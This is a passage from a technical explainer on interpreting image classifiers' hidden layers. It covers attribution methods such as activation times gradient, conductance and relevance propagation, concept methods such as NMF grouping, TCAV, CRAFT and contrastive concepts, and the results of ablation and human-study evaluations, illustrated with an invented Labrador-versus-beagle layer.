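A unit that responds to both cats and cars would be hard to interpret even with better pictures, so Olah and colleagues suggest changing the units. A layer's activations at one position are a point in a space with one axis per channel, and a direction between the axes represents a combination of channels. For example, adding a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit gives a direction whose picture is a black-and-white mosaic. A semantic dictionary can list activations along such directions just as well as along the original axes.

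Good directions are hard to find. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often seem meaningful, but less often than single channels do. Researchers now commonly learn directions with sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent the activations with a few features from a large dictionary.

Colin and colleagues tested how well people understand such features in six vision transformers. Participants saw an optimised picture, nine photographs and heatmaps of where the feature was active, then clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph, so they couldn't succeed by ruling out a wrong answer. On a scale where 50 is chance, the typical score ranged from 71 for DINOv2, trained without labels, to 86 for ViT-B, trained on labelled images. The scores suggest that people can learn a good deal about these features, at least when they see all three kinds of evidence.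 The study didn't include the networks' original units, so we can't tell from it how much the change of directions contributed.

In a second task, participants described features in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Average confidence was highest for DINOv2, at 3.68, although its features were the hardest to locate and people agreed least on what they were. Confidence differed only slightly between the networks and did not reflect how much less well people understood some networks' features than others.

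## Tracing a decision through positions, channels and layers

A semantic dictionary sorts detectors by how strongly they respond to a photograph. To rank them by their effect on a class, the program has to attribute the class score to the hidden layer.

### One number for every activation

The displays in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* start from the same estimate as the multi-directional saliency map, activation times gradient, computed separately for every activation:

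$$R_c(x,y,k) = A_k(x,y)\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(x,y)}$$

This is a linear approximation, because it treats everything between the hidden layer and the class score as a weighted sum. The result can be negative even though activations can't, in which case the detector counts against the class. One backward pass gives the values for the whole activation cube.

In the invented layer, the class scores are weighted sums of the activations, so the estimate is exact. The table leaves out stripes, which contribute nothing to either breed, and P3 and P4, where ears and fur are inactive.

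| Position | Ear for Labrador | Fur for Labrador | Ear for beagle | Fur for beagle | Ear, difference | Fur, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | −2 | +3 |
| P2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | −1 | +1.5 |
| Whole channel | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 0 | −3 | +4.5 |

Adding up the channels at each position gives the spatial maps from earlier, with 5 points at P1 for Labrador and 4 for beagle. Rebuffi and colleagues describe this sum as a vote among the channels. The map shows the total at each position but not how much each channel contributed.

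Adding up the positions for each channel gives the bottom row. Its last two entries show the reason, which wasn't visible in the spatial maps: the fur's lead for Labrador is larger than the ears' lead for beagle. But the channel totals don't show where the evidence was, so in a photograph of two dogs, the user couldn't tell whose ears had counted. A channel that helps a class in one place and hurts it in another could even add up to zero and not appear in the display.

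Showing both sets of totals still loses information. Suppose the ears contribute 2 points on the left dog and the fur contributes 2 points on the right dog. Each position and each channel then has a total of 2. The totals would be the same if the fur contributed on the left and the ears on the right. Only the individual activations distinguish the two cases, and Inception 4d has 103,488 of them for every photograph. Olah and colleagues consider a display of all of them complete but far too large for people to use.

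The formula works at any hidden layer. Unlike Grad-CAM, it keeps a separate derivative for each position, which seems to help in earlier layers. In the brightest-point test that Rebuffi and colleagues ran on a ResNet50, linear approximation scored 90.2% at its best single layer and 91.2% when they combined maps from all layers. On harder photographs, with small objects and other classes present, combining maps raised the score from 81.9% to 83.8%. The gains are small, and they come from the best of several ways of weighting the layers.

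### The channel display

The opening figure of the 2018 article lets the user compare two possible classes for a photograph. It shows each channel of Inception 4d as an optimised picture and uses attribution to filter the channels for the two classes. Hovering over a channel displays a heatmap of where in the photograph that channel was active.

A user comparing Labrador with beagle in the invented layer would see a floppy ear and a patch of golden fur, each with its contribution to the two scores. Hovering over the fur would light up P1 and, half as brightly, P2. The user could conclude that the network classified the dog as a Labrador because of its coat, and that the ears alone would have favoured beagle.

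A larger version of the display covers several layers. Hovering over a channel also updates a legend of the classes it supports most, which shows whether the fur channel supports only Labradors or other breeds as well. Clicking on a channel shows which lower-layer channels contributed most to it and which higher-layer channels it supports most. Olah and colleagues found that saliency maps lack this kind of drill-down.

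The heatmap in this display shows activations, while the ranking of the channels depends on attributions. In the invented layer, a heatmap of attributions would have the same pattern, because a channel has the same weight everywhere. In a real middle layer, the heatmap can be bright where a channel is very active but hardly affects the class. Users could easily assume that the channel affected the class there.

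### From one layer to the next

Attribution between hidden layers uses the same formula, with a higher activation in place of the class score. If $a_i$ is an activation in a lower layer and $a_j$ one in a higher layer, the contribution of the first to the second is

$$R_{i \to j} = a_i\,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial a_i}$$

Suppose the floppy-ear detector at P1 takes its input from three simpler detectors, for a curved outline, a brown patch and a straight edge. Their activations are 1.5, 2 and 0.5, and their weights are 1, 0.5 and −1. The outline therefore contributes 1.5 to the floppy-ear detector's activation, the patch 1 and the edge −0.5, which add up to 2, as before. Since each unit of that activation adds 1 point to Labrador and 2 to beagle, the outline contributes 1.5 points to Labrador and 3 to beagle through this detector.

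GoogLeNet also has max-pooling layers, which shrink a grid by keeping only the largest activation in each small window. If a window contains 4, 3, 2 and 1, the output is 4, and a slight change in the other three has no effect. The gradient therefore goes entirely to the largest activation, even if another is almost as large. According to Olah and colleagues, this fills the spatial maps with noise and checkerboard patterns.

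The correction divides the gradient among the activations in proportion to their size, then cancels out the remaining checkerboard. In the example, the four activations get 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of the gradient instead of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Multiplying by the activations gives 1.6, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, which add up to 3, although the window's output is 4. The correction makes the maps easier to read, but it changes the sum of their values, and the maps no longer show how the score would respond to a small change.

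### Following one channel back to the image

Hovering in the 2018 display shows where a channel was active. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, developed a method that shows where it counted towards the chosen class. Their starting point is layer-wise relevance propagation, in which a unit $j$ that has received relevance $R_j$ passes it on to the units below in proportion to what each contributed to its input. The new method adds a switch $m_j$:

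$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{h} a_h w_{hj}}\; m_j R_j$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight that connects unit $i$ to unit $j$. In the layer under study, $m_j$ is 1 for the chosen channel and 0 for all others. In every other layer, $m_j$ is 1 for all units, so the ordinary method is unchanged there.

For "Labrador" in the invented layer, relevance propagation assigns 3 of the 7.5 points to ears and 4.5 to fur. If the user chooses fur, the program deletes the 3 points for ears and passes the 4.5 for fur down to the pixels. The resulting heatmap shows which parts of the photograph supported "Labrador" through the fur channel. The basic rule above neither adds nor removes relevance along the way, so the heatmap's values add up to 4.5.

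Achtibat and colleagues found that ordinary heatmaps for a bird classifier almost always highlighted the head or upper body, whatever the species. For a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, they separated the evidence by channel and found channels that detected a red spot and black eyes on the head, and dots on the torso. The dotted texture mattered most for this classification, but the ordinary heatmap didn't make that clear.

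Activation is a poor substitute for relevance, as another example shows. Four channels of a VGG-16 network all responded to buttons and keys, and their activation maps for the same photograph looked partly alike. For a photograph of a remote control, two channels for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control", while one for keyboard keys counted against it. For a laptop, the signs were almost reversed. The fourth channel had little effect on either class but was important for "typewriter keyboard". Merging the four channels because they respond to similar things would lose the distinction the network uses to tell these objects apart.

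The same problem affects the example photographs that show what a channel detects. Achtibat and colleagues therefore choose photographs in which the channel is most relevant to the classification, instead of those that activate it most. One VGG-16 channel responded most strongly to brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes, but the classes for which it was most relevant were alligator, limousine and crocodile. In the ambulance photograph that activated it most, it ranked only 27th in relevance among its layer's channels, whereas it ranked second in the top alligator photograph. Its detection of coarse patterns was apparently more useful for reptile skin than for fruit and vegetables.

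### Reading an attribution graph

The program can draw a graph of what a channel is built from by repeating the procedure from layer to layer. It keeps the relevance of one channel, finds the channels below that receive most of it, and follows each of these in a separate backward pass. A single pass would mix the contributions that reach a low-level detector by different routes. The arrows in the graph are wider where more relevance flows.

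For a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, Achtibat and colleagues examined a channel they called "animal on branch". The graph connects it to detectors for horizontal wood and brown knobbly shapes, and to detectors for colourful feathers and threads. In a leopard photograph, a channel they called "animal in dry grassland" drew mostly on detectors for vegetation and partly on detectors for spots. A user could not have told from the name alone how much of this channel's evidence came from the background.

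Each graph applies to one photograph. The bee-eater graph shows how branches and feathers activated the channel in that image, and another image might activate it through different detectors. Achtibat and colleagues chose the names by looking at example images, so the graph can show the flow of relevance correctly but have misleading labels.

The paper's appendix describes three cases where the researchers could not find good labels. For a lampshade, three of the five most relevant channels might have responded to the brushy texture of the shade or to its lower edge, and the heatmaps did not show which. For a koala, four channels responded to the face, but it was unclear whether they detected fur, an eye or something else. A fifth seemed to detect a tapered shape with no obvious connection to the animal. For a grey catbird, the example photographs all showed birds, and it was hard to see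 what else they had in common.

More varied example photographs might make the grey catbird clearer, and Achtibat and colleagues suggest looking at lower-level channels for the lampshade. These remedies may not help if a channel responds to several unrelated things or to a pattern that people have no concept for.

### What users can ask

Users can ask more questions with hidden-layer attribution than with a map over pixels. The table is written for users who know what the channels detect.

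| Question | Saliency map over pixels | Hidden-layer attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the evidence for this class? | Yes | Yes, but more coarsely in late layers |
| Which detector supplied it? | No | Yes, by channel |
| Where did that detector count? | No | Yes, by single activation or by tracing the channel back to the pixels |
| Which other classes does the detector support? | No | Yes, by repeating the attribution for each class |
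| What is the detector built from? | No | Yes, from layer to layer |
| Why this class and not another? | Only if the evidence differs in place or strength | Yes, if different channels supply it |
| What would happen without the detector? | No | Only as an estimate, unless one switches it off |

The last question often matters most to someone who has found a suspicious detector. Achtibat and colleagues found that, to recognise safes, a VGG-16 network used channels that respond to white lettering, because some of the photographs had a watermark across the middle. They switched off the 20 most relevant channels in that area one by one. The network became less confident, but the watermark was not decisive, since the network could still identify the safe from other features.

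Another VGG-16 network recognised "swimming trunks" largely from bare skin, hair and water. Switching off the channels for skin made its confidence fall quickly. Attribution had ranked the suspicious channels highly in both cases, but only switching them off showed that the network needed them in this case and not in the earlier one.

### Where the linear estimate goes wrong

Activation times gradient can miss a detector that mattered. Suppose a detector raises the class score by its own activation until the score reaches 1, and then has no further effect. If its activation is 2, the gradient is zero and so is the attribution, although removing the detector would lower the score from 1 to 0. The method can also overstate a detector's effect. If a detector raises the score only by the amount its activation exceeds 1, an activation of 1.1 adds 0.1 to the score. But the gradient is 1, so the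 attribution is 1.1, eleven times the detector's actual contribution.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, describe both failures, though each of their printed examples contains a slip that the versions above correct. Their solution, called conductance, starts with a blank image and gradually fades in the photograph. At each step the program multiplies the current gradient by the change in activation, then adds up the products:

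$$C_k = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k}\,\frac{dA_k}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 for the blank image to 1 for the photograph, and $A_k$ is a single activation. The formula gives the correct values of 1 and 0.1 in the two examples. The values for a whole layer add up to the photograph's score minus the blank image's score. The original method was slow to compute, but Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that it is equivalent to the simpler formula above, which standard software can compute.

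When detectors work together, conductance still has to divide the credit between them. Suppose the score is the product of an ear activation of 2 and a fur activation of 3, or 6. Removing either one would reduce the score to 0. Activation times gradient gives each 6 points, which together is twice the score. With conductance, the split depends on how the activations rise from zero. If the ear activation reaches its full value first, the score stays at 0 until the fur activation rises, so the fur gets all 6 points. The ear gets them if the order is reversed, and each gets 3 if both rise together at a steady rate.

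Olah and colleagues call this path dependence. All three divisions add up to 6, and no measurement of the network can show which is right. Conductance selects one division by following the activations as the photograph fades in, so the answer depends on the choice of starting image and on which detector responds first. Olah and colleagues suggest that displays could show users how much an attribution depends on the path, though their own displays don't.

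### Neighbouring layers

Olah and colleagues argue that path dependence is clearly not a concern between adjacent layers, because the connection between them is essentially linear. For layers further apart, they report from experience, without giving measurements, that attribution from high-level features to the output is much more consistent than attribution from the input.

The ear detector with three inputs partly supports the first claim. Removing the curved outline lowers its activation from 2 to 0.5, which matches the outline's attribution of 1.5. But if the user removes both the outline and the brown patch, the weighted sum is −0.5 and the ReLU replaces it with zero, so the activation falls by 2 instead of the predicted 2.5. If the straight edge had an activation of 3 instead of 0.5, the ear detector would be inactive and all three attributions would be zero. The user could then not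 see from the display that the straight edge had suppressed the ear detector. Attribution between adjacent layers is thus reliable for explaining why a detector is active, but much less so for explaining why one is inactive.

The path from one layer to the next in the 2018 display is short, but it is not always a single linear step. The layers shown are GoogLeNet's Inception modules, and in the design by Szegedy and colleagues, most routes through a module contain either two convolutions, each with its own ReLU, or a max-pooling step.

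Newer designs called residual networks, such as ResNet, have shortcuts that carry information past a layer. In a ResNet34, Achtibat and colleagues found that one layer received over half of the relevance on average and another received less than 1%. When they switched off every channel in the less relevant layer, the network kept more than 80% of its confidence. A user who opened a channel display at that layer would be looking at detectors that had little effect on the decision.

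In a vision transformer, every component adds its output to a shared stream from which all later components read. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, argue that ranking the components is therefore not enough, because it shows what information the network encodes but not how it travels. They search for the important connections instead:

1. They take a photograph of, say, a zebra, and a copy in which an image generator has replaced the zebra with plausible background.
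2. For one connection at a time, they replace what it carries for the original photograph with what it carries for the copy.
3. If the class score hardly changes compared with the other classes, they leave that replacement in place and move on to the next connection.
4. At the end, they check how accurately the network classifies photographs when only the remaining connections carry information about the zebra.

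The resulting circuit shows what a decision is built from. Finding it by intervention doesn't require assuming linearity, but takes many more runs of the network than attribution does. Żukowska and colleagues note that faster methods estimate each connection's importance from gradients but lose some accuracy.

### Checking attributions by switching channels off

Researchers can test hidden-layer attribution directly by switching off a channel (ablation) and comparing the drop in the class score with the predicted drop. Dhamdhere and colleagues did this with GoogLeNet on 100 ImageNet photographs. For each measure of importance, they took the ten highest-ranked channels per photograph and correlated the measure with the effect of ablation.

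| Measure of importance | Correlation with ablation |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 0.92 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Average gradient along the path | 0.49 |
| Activation alone | 0.07 |

The near-zero result for activation is notable because a semantic dictionary sorts its entries by activation. How strongly a network detects something barely predicts how much the class score depends on it, at least among the most active channels.

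The simple formula did best, ahead of Dhamdhere and colleagues' own method. They consider the test biased in the formula's favour, because removing one channel at a time is much like measuring a gradient. This is a good reason to be cautious about using the result to choose between methods. But the test is the right one for a user who wants to know what would happen without one channel, and the formula in the 2018 displays passed it on the same network those displays use. The correlations are not strictly comparable, though, because each measure was tested on its own top ten channels.

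In a second test, Dhamdhere and colleagues used each measure to pick channels for telling five classes apart, then trained a small classifier on those channels. With five channels, average accuracy over four sets of classes was 69% for conductance and 57% for activation times gradient. With twenty channels, the accuracies were closer, at 88% and 84%. Activation times gradient seems to predict the effect of one removal well but to be less good at finding the few channels that characterise a class.

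Only a few channels usually matter for a given photograph. Switching off an average of 3.7 of GoogLeNet's 5,484 channels, starting with those of highest conductance, changed the network's answer. Achtibat and colleagues ran a similar test on the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, using 250 photographs it had classified confidently. Switching off the 14 most relevant of the layer's 512 channels cut the network's confidence by 85%.

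This helps anyone reading a channel display, but it took 58 channels, not 14, to account for 85% of the evidence as measured by relevance. Removing a few strong channels can let another class score higher, which sharply lowers confidence even though much of the evidence remains. A channel's share of the attribution is therefore a poor guide to how much confidence the network would lose without it.

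The effect of removing units is harder to predict when several are removed together. Shrikumar and colleagues removed a tenth of the units in a layer of a network for handwritten digits and compared the change in the output with the sum of the units' attributions. In the second layer, the sum was off by 256 on average for conductance, and by the same amount for the gradient multiplied by each unit's difference from its value for a blank image. DeepLIFT, which passes such differences back through the network by fixed rules, was off by 146. Following a path, as conductance does, brought no benefit here and took about 40 times as long. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against expecting the simple gradient to do as well on other networks, where saturation may be a bigger problem.

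Most later research on this question is on language models. Researchers there often use activation patching, which replaces a hidden activation with its value for a different input. Attribution patching saves time by estimating the effect of that replacement as the difference between the two values multiplied by the gradient. If the replacement value is zero, this is the formula of Olah and colleagues with the sign reversed, so the failures of attribution patching are relevant to their displays.

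*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) lists several known failures, including effects that cancel out, gradients that no longer apply once the activation changes, and a systematic bias from the softmax function. *RelP* (2025) gets closer to the true effects by replacing the gradients with coefficients from relevance propagation, the method behind the attribution graphs above. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) makes a few real interventions and uses the errors they reveal to correct the other estimates. It also notes that accurate estimates for single components don't guarantee a correct prediction when several change at once, which agrees with the digit experiment.

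*DifFRACT* (2026) applies a similar test to whole attribution graphs. It builds the graphs for an image generator, using a simplified stand-in for the network, and then removes one feature at a time from the original network. For features in the part of the network that processes the image, the predicted and actual effects had an average rank correlation of 0.68. The graph usually ranks strong influences above weak ones, but the exact order is often wrong.

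Ablation can also expose errors in pixel maps that common tests miss. One such test uncovers a photograph's pixels in the map's order of importance and measures how quickly the network's confidence returns. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) created maps that score as high as possible on this test. They then switched off the channels that had supported the classification of the original photograph, one by one, until the probability fell by at least half. When they repeated the test with those channels off, the maps kept about 80% of their score.

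So the highlighted pixels had produced the right answer largely through channels that the network had not relied on for the full photograph. Zhang and McMillan reduced the problem by blocking changes to the map that would push hidden activations away from their original values.

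## Grouping hidden activity into a few concepts

Even a display that shows only channel totals has 528 entries for Inception 4d. It can leave out the channels with the least attribution, but many of the rest each affect the answer slightly. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* estimates that a person would need hours to go through them. A shorter summary should be possible, because many channels are active together so often that a reader could treat them as one, and many others are hardly active.

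### From a cube to a few groups

To find such groups, Olah and colleagues flatten the activation cube into a table with one row per position and one column per channel. For Inception 4d, the table $A$ has 196 rows and 528 columns. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) approximates it as the product of two much smaller tables:

$$A \approx U W^\top, \qquad U \ge 0,\quad W \ge 0$$

Each column of $W$ describes one group by listing how much of every channel belongs to it. The matching column of $U$ gives the group's strength at every position. The program looks for values of $U$ and $W$ that minimise the squared differences between $A$ and the product. With six groups, $U$ and $W$ together contain 6 × (196 + 528) = 4,344 numbers. The user sees only six pictures, one optimised for each group's mixture of channels, and six heatmaps.

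Methods that allow negative numbers can approximate the same table more accurately, because one group can cancel part of another. But a group such as "dog's head minus grass" is hard to picture. In the experience of Olah and colleagues, groups that can only be added together seem more independent and more meaningful. Ruling out negative numbers also suits the data, since activations after a ReLU are never negative.

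The invented layer needs only two groups.

| Group | Ear, fur, stripes | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1, 0.5, 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

At P1, the dog group gives 2 × (1, 0.5, 0) = (2, 1, 0), which matches the original activations. The other positions match too. A user would see a golden, floppy ear on the dog and stripes on the cat.

This summary is exact, but it hides the reason for the classification. The user learns that the dog group favours Labrador by 1.5 points, but not that the fur outweighed the ears. NMF put fur and ears in one group because they always occur together in the same proportions. Even when the reconstruction is perfect, the groups may therefore lose distinctions that a classifier relies on.

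### Choosing what to preserve

Olah and colleagues recommend factorising a table of activations to summarize what the network detected, a table of attributions to summarize what caused its answer, and a table of gradients to summarize what would change that answer. A designer can also balance the three.

In the invented layer, the gradient of the Labrador score is (1, 3, 0) at every position, so one group reproduces the whole gradient table. Its heatmap is uniform, even over the empty background. The heatmap correctly shows that an ear or golden fur would raise the score anywhere, but it doesn't show where the photograph contains them.

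The attributions for Labrador are (2, 3, 0) at P1 and (1, 1.5, 0) at P2. One group is again enough, and it combines ears and fur but no longer includes the cat. Only the attributions for "Labrador minus beagle" separate ears from fur, because the ears have negative values and the fur has positive values. NMF can't use negative numbers, so the program would have to factorise the two signs separately. It would then identify fur as evidence for Labrador and ears as evidence for beagle.

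When a display shows several layers, the groups in one layer also need to fit those in the next. Olah and colleagues split each activation into one entry for each group in the later layer, in proportion to the size of its attribution to that group. If a brown-patch channel supports a dog group in one place and a sofa group in another, the factorisation can then separate the two uses. They say they are not confident this is the best method.

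All these groups apply only to a single photograph, and Olah and colleagues warn that they would not work well on another. A user therefore can't check how often a group affects a class, or whether an odd group was a coincidence. Those checks require concepts that keep the same meaning across photographs.

### Concepts named in advance

One way to get such concepts is to let the user define them. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, did this with a method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). To test whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", it works as follows:

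1. The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. Some of the experiments used only 30 pictures of a concept.
2. The program records the activations that both sets cause in a chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the sets apart.
3. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, on the side of the striped pictures, becomes the concept vector $v$.
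4. For each zebra photograph, the program calculates how fast the class score rises when the activations move a little in that direction. This is the directional derivative, $\nabla S_c \cdot v$.
5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which the derivative is positive.

In the invented layer, a perfect vector for golden fur would be (0, 1, 0), which would give the correct derivatives of 3 for Labrador and 0 for beagle. But if all the example pictures showed golden retrievers, which also have floppy ears, the vector might be (0.6, 0.8, 0). The derivative would then be 3 for Labrador and 1.2 for beagle, and the user would wrongly conclude that golden fur counts towards beagles.

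Kim and colleagues also found such associations in their experiments. When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes. To separate related concepts, users can train the classifier to distinguish stripes from dots and meshes instead of from random pictures.

Even a random set of pictures produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. Red for fire engines and stripes for zebras were among the concepts that passed.

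The score depends only on the signs of the derivatives, so a concept with a slight effect on every photograph can score as high as one with a large effect. In a network that ends in pooling and a weighted sum, the last layer has the same gradient for every photograph, so for any one vector the score there can only be 0 or 1. The derivative also measures sensitivity rather than contribution, so it can be positive for stripes in a photograph that contains none, much as an input gradient can be large at a pixel that contributed nothing.

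TCAV also tests only the concepts that users think of. For example, few people would have collected pictures of ski pants to find out why a network detects a shovel in a photograph of an astronaut.

### Concepts discovered in the data

ACE, which Ghorbani and colleagues published in 2019, looks for concepts automatically. It cuts the photographs of a class into segments, enlarges each one, fills the area around it with a fixed value, and groups segments that cause similar activations. It then discards unrepresentative groups, such as those from a single photograph, and ranks the rest with TCAV.

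Fel and colleagues see several problems with this. The artificial fill can affect the activations, the clean-up may throw away information, and each segment can belong to only one group, even if it shows both an ear and fur. Their own method, CRAFT, which found "dirt" and "ski pants" in the astronaut photograph, uses NMF instead:

1. It collects the photographs that the network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, since these may reveal biases.
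2. It cuts random rectangular crops from them and enlarges each crop to full size. Networks often train on crops anyway, so no fill is necessary.
3. It records the activations of each crop in a late layer and averages every channel over all positions, which gives one row per crop.
4. It factorises the resulting table. Each column of $W$ is now a concept for the whole class, and $U$ gives the amount of each concept in each crop.

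For a new photograph, the program keeps $W$ fixed and looks for the non-negative amounts that best reproduce the activations. For the class "chain saw", Fel and colleagues extracted concepts that seemed to be parts of the tool (the engine and the blade), the person (a human head and jeans) and the surroundings (vegetation and a tree trunk).

Adding more photographs can separate features that a single one can't. Suppose the table for the invented layer also includes a crop of a beagle, with activations (2, 0, 0). Two groups can no longer reproduce the table exactly. Three groups can, but they could be "ear", "fur" and "stripes" or "ear", "ear with fur" and "stripes". Adding a crop with golden fur and no ears, (0, 1, 0), makes the first set the only exact solution. Random crops help because some cut off the ears. With real data there is usually no exact solution, and different factorisations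 can fit about equally well.

### Splitting and ranking CRAFT's concepts

Some concepts remain hard to understand because they mix several things. Fel and colleagues attribute this to the last layers, which merge the different parts of a class as they map all its photographs to the same answer. To split such a concept into sub-concepts, CRAFT can take the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest and factorise their activations in an earlier layer. The user can repeat this step.

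To test the concepts on people, Fel and colleagues showed them five crops from one class, one of which came from a different concept, and asked them to find the intruder. Guessing would give 20%. The 36 machine-learning experts were right 70.2% of the time for concepts and 74.8% for sub-concepts, a difference that was not significant. The 37 laypeople were right 61.1% and 67.0% of the time, a difference that was just significant. In a second test, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts and chose the group it fitted better. Both experts and laypeople chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time.

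The intruder test shows that people find the groups coherent. The second result is less informative, because a narrower group usually resembles its members more closely. Neither test shows that the network uses the concepts.

CRAFT measures this separately. It multiplies the amount of each concept by its own random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations from the altered amounts, and runs the rest of the network on them. If $M_i$ is the random factor for concept $i$, $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the other factors and $Y$ is the class score, the importance of the concept is its total Sobol index:

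$$T_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The numerator measures how much the score varies when only concept $i$ changes, averaged over different settings of the other concepts. Suppose ears and fur are separate concepts that contribute 3 and 4.5 points to the Labrador score. The variances are proportional to the squares of these contributions, 9 and 20.25, so the indices are 0.31 and 0.69.

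The index also accounts for interactions between concepts. If the score is the product of an ear activation of 2 and a fur activation of 3, both concepts get an index of 0.57, whichever the program processes first. The indices add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction.

However, variance has no sign, so the indices don't show whether a concept counts for or against a class. For the difference between Labrador and beagle, ears contribute −3 and fur +4.5, but the indices are again 0.31 and 0.69. A user who wants to know why one class beat another would have to find out separately which concepts counted against the winning class.

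Fel and colleagues removed concepts in order of importance and measured how fast the class score fell across more than 100,000 images. The score fell faster when they ranked the concepts by Sobol index than by TCAV score. They ran this test on activations rebuilt from the concepts, so it can't show whether the factorisation left out something important.

CRAFT can also draw a heatmap for each concept. No simple formula links a concept's amount to the activations, because the program searches for the amount that fits best. But the best fit must satisfy certain equations, which determine how the amount would change if the activations changed slightly. Backpropagation can then continue down to the pixels, and Grad-CAM or another method can explain the amount of "dirt" instead of the score for "shovel". The heatmap shows where the network detected the concept, which may differ from where the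 concept affected the class. In tests of how well explanations help people predict a classifier's answers, CRAFT did better than ordinary heatmaps in two of three tasks.

### Six concepts for a class, and for a contrast

CRAFT finds concepts and then ranks them, whereas Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, estimate contributions to the class score before finding concepts. They take up to 60 photographs that the network assigns to a class, estimate how much each position in a hidden layer contributed to the class score, and set positions with negative contributions to zero. They multiply the activations at the remaining positions by their contributions and factorise the result into six concepts. They illustrate each concept with image crops from a set of 50,000 photographs, choosing the crops whose activations are closest in direction to the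 concept.

An explanation is tested by stacking the best crop for each of its six concepts into one image and checking whether the network assigns that image to the class. Crops from photographs of the class might pass because the network already recognises them, so a stricter version uses only photographs that the network assigns to other classes. In one such test, the network labelled a stack of six crops "basketball", although it had labelled the photographs they came from balloon, racket, volleyball (twice), wooden spoon and rugby ball.

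| Network and layer | All crops allowed | Only crops from other predicted classes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, last layer | 94.1% | 71.0% |
| ResNet50, earlier layer | 56.3% | 30.0% |
| ResNet34, last layer | 92.5% | 65.4% |
| ResNet34, earlier layer | 34.3% | 20.0% |
| Robust ResNet50, last layer | 72.8% | 42.9% |
| Robust ResNet50, earlier layer | 22.0% | 14.0% |

The percentages are the share of the 1,000 ImageNet classes that passed. The robust network had extra training to resist images designed to fool it.

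The six concepts are often enough to make the network predict the class, and the user can see what went into the test. The high scores for the last layer are less surprising than they look, because a ResNet's class score is a weighted sum of that layer's pooled activations. Crops chosen for activations that favour a class will therefore tend to give that class a high score. Herdt and Otero Baguer also note that the last layer may be harder to interpret, and they acknowledge that their procedure can fool the network, since a person wouldn't recognise six stacked crops as a basketball. Passing the test therefore doesn't prove that the network uses these concepts to recognise ordinary photographs of the class.

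Separate explanations of similar classes can be almost useless. In an earlier layer of the robust ResNet50, the concepts for both Alaskan malamute and Siberian husky were mostly noses, eyes, ears and fur. The malamute crops also failed the test, with an average probability of 0.37 for Eskimo dog and 0.14 for malamute.

Herdt and Otero Baguer therefore trained a linear classifier to separate the hidden activations that support one breed from those that support the other. If $x$ is the list of activations at one position, and $w$ and $b$ are the weights and constant of this classifier, they replace $x$ with

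$$x' = \max(w \cdot x + b,\; 0)\; x$$

and factorise as before. Positions typical of huskies disappear, and positions typical of malamutes count for more. With the new crops, the probability of malamute rose to 0.50. Three of the six malamute concepts now appeared to show dog feet on grass, grass, and the tops of human heads, while one husky concept showed larger eyes.

Grass or people in a photograph don't show which breed the dog is, so this looked like a bias. To test it, the researchers pasted a person into the lower right corner of 60 photographs that the network had labelled "husky".

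| Average probability | Siberian husky | Alaskan malamute |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 0.377 | 0.203 |
| With the person | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| With a black patch instead | 0.342 | 0.189 |

The black patch shows that covering part of the photograph doesn't explain the change. But the cut-out of the person came from a photograph the network had labelled "malamute", so it might have contained other evidence for that breed. Cut-outs from photographs of other classes would have been a better test. Even so, the contrast gave the researchers a suspicion they could check, which the separate explanations had not.

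The method changes the weight of each position but not the mixture of channels there. In the invented layer, P1 would still contain ears and fur in a 2 to 1 ratio, so the Labrador concept would still include the ears, which favour beagle. The method works best when the distinguishing features are in different places, like grass and a dog's head.

Herdt and Otero Baguer also shifted the activations of whole photographs from one class towards another along the direction $w$. The most effective of ten shift sizes changed the answer to the intended class for 34% of randomly chosen class pairs with the ordinary ResNet50, and for 80% with the robust one. A direction that separates two classes well therefore often fails to change the answer from one to the other.

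### Tying named concepts to places

Someone still has to name discovered concepts. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) starts with the names instead. A language model lists visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill, and a segmentation program outlines them in photographs. ConEx keeps attributes that appear in at least 15% of a class's photographs and cover enough of the object, which left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet.

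The vector for a concept is the average activation of 100 segments that show it minus the average of 100 segments that show other concepts. To keep the rest of the photograph out of these averages, the program masks it in every layer. Averaging the vector over positions gives one weight $v_h$ per channel $h$, which produces a map of where the network detects the concept:

$$M(x,y) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_h v_h A_h(x,y)\Big)$$

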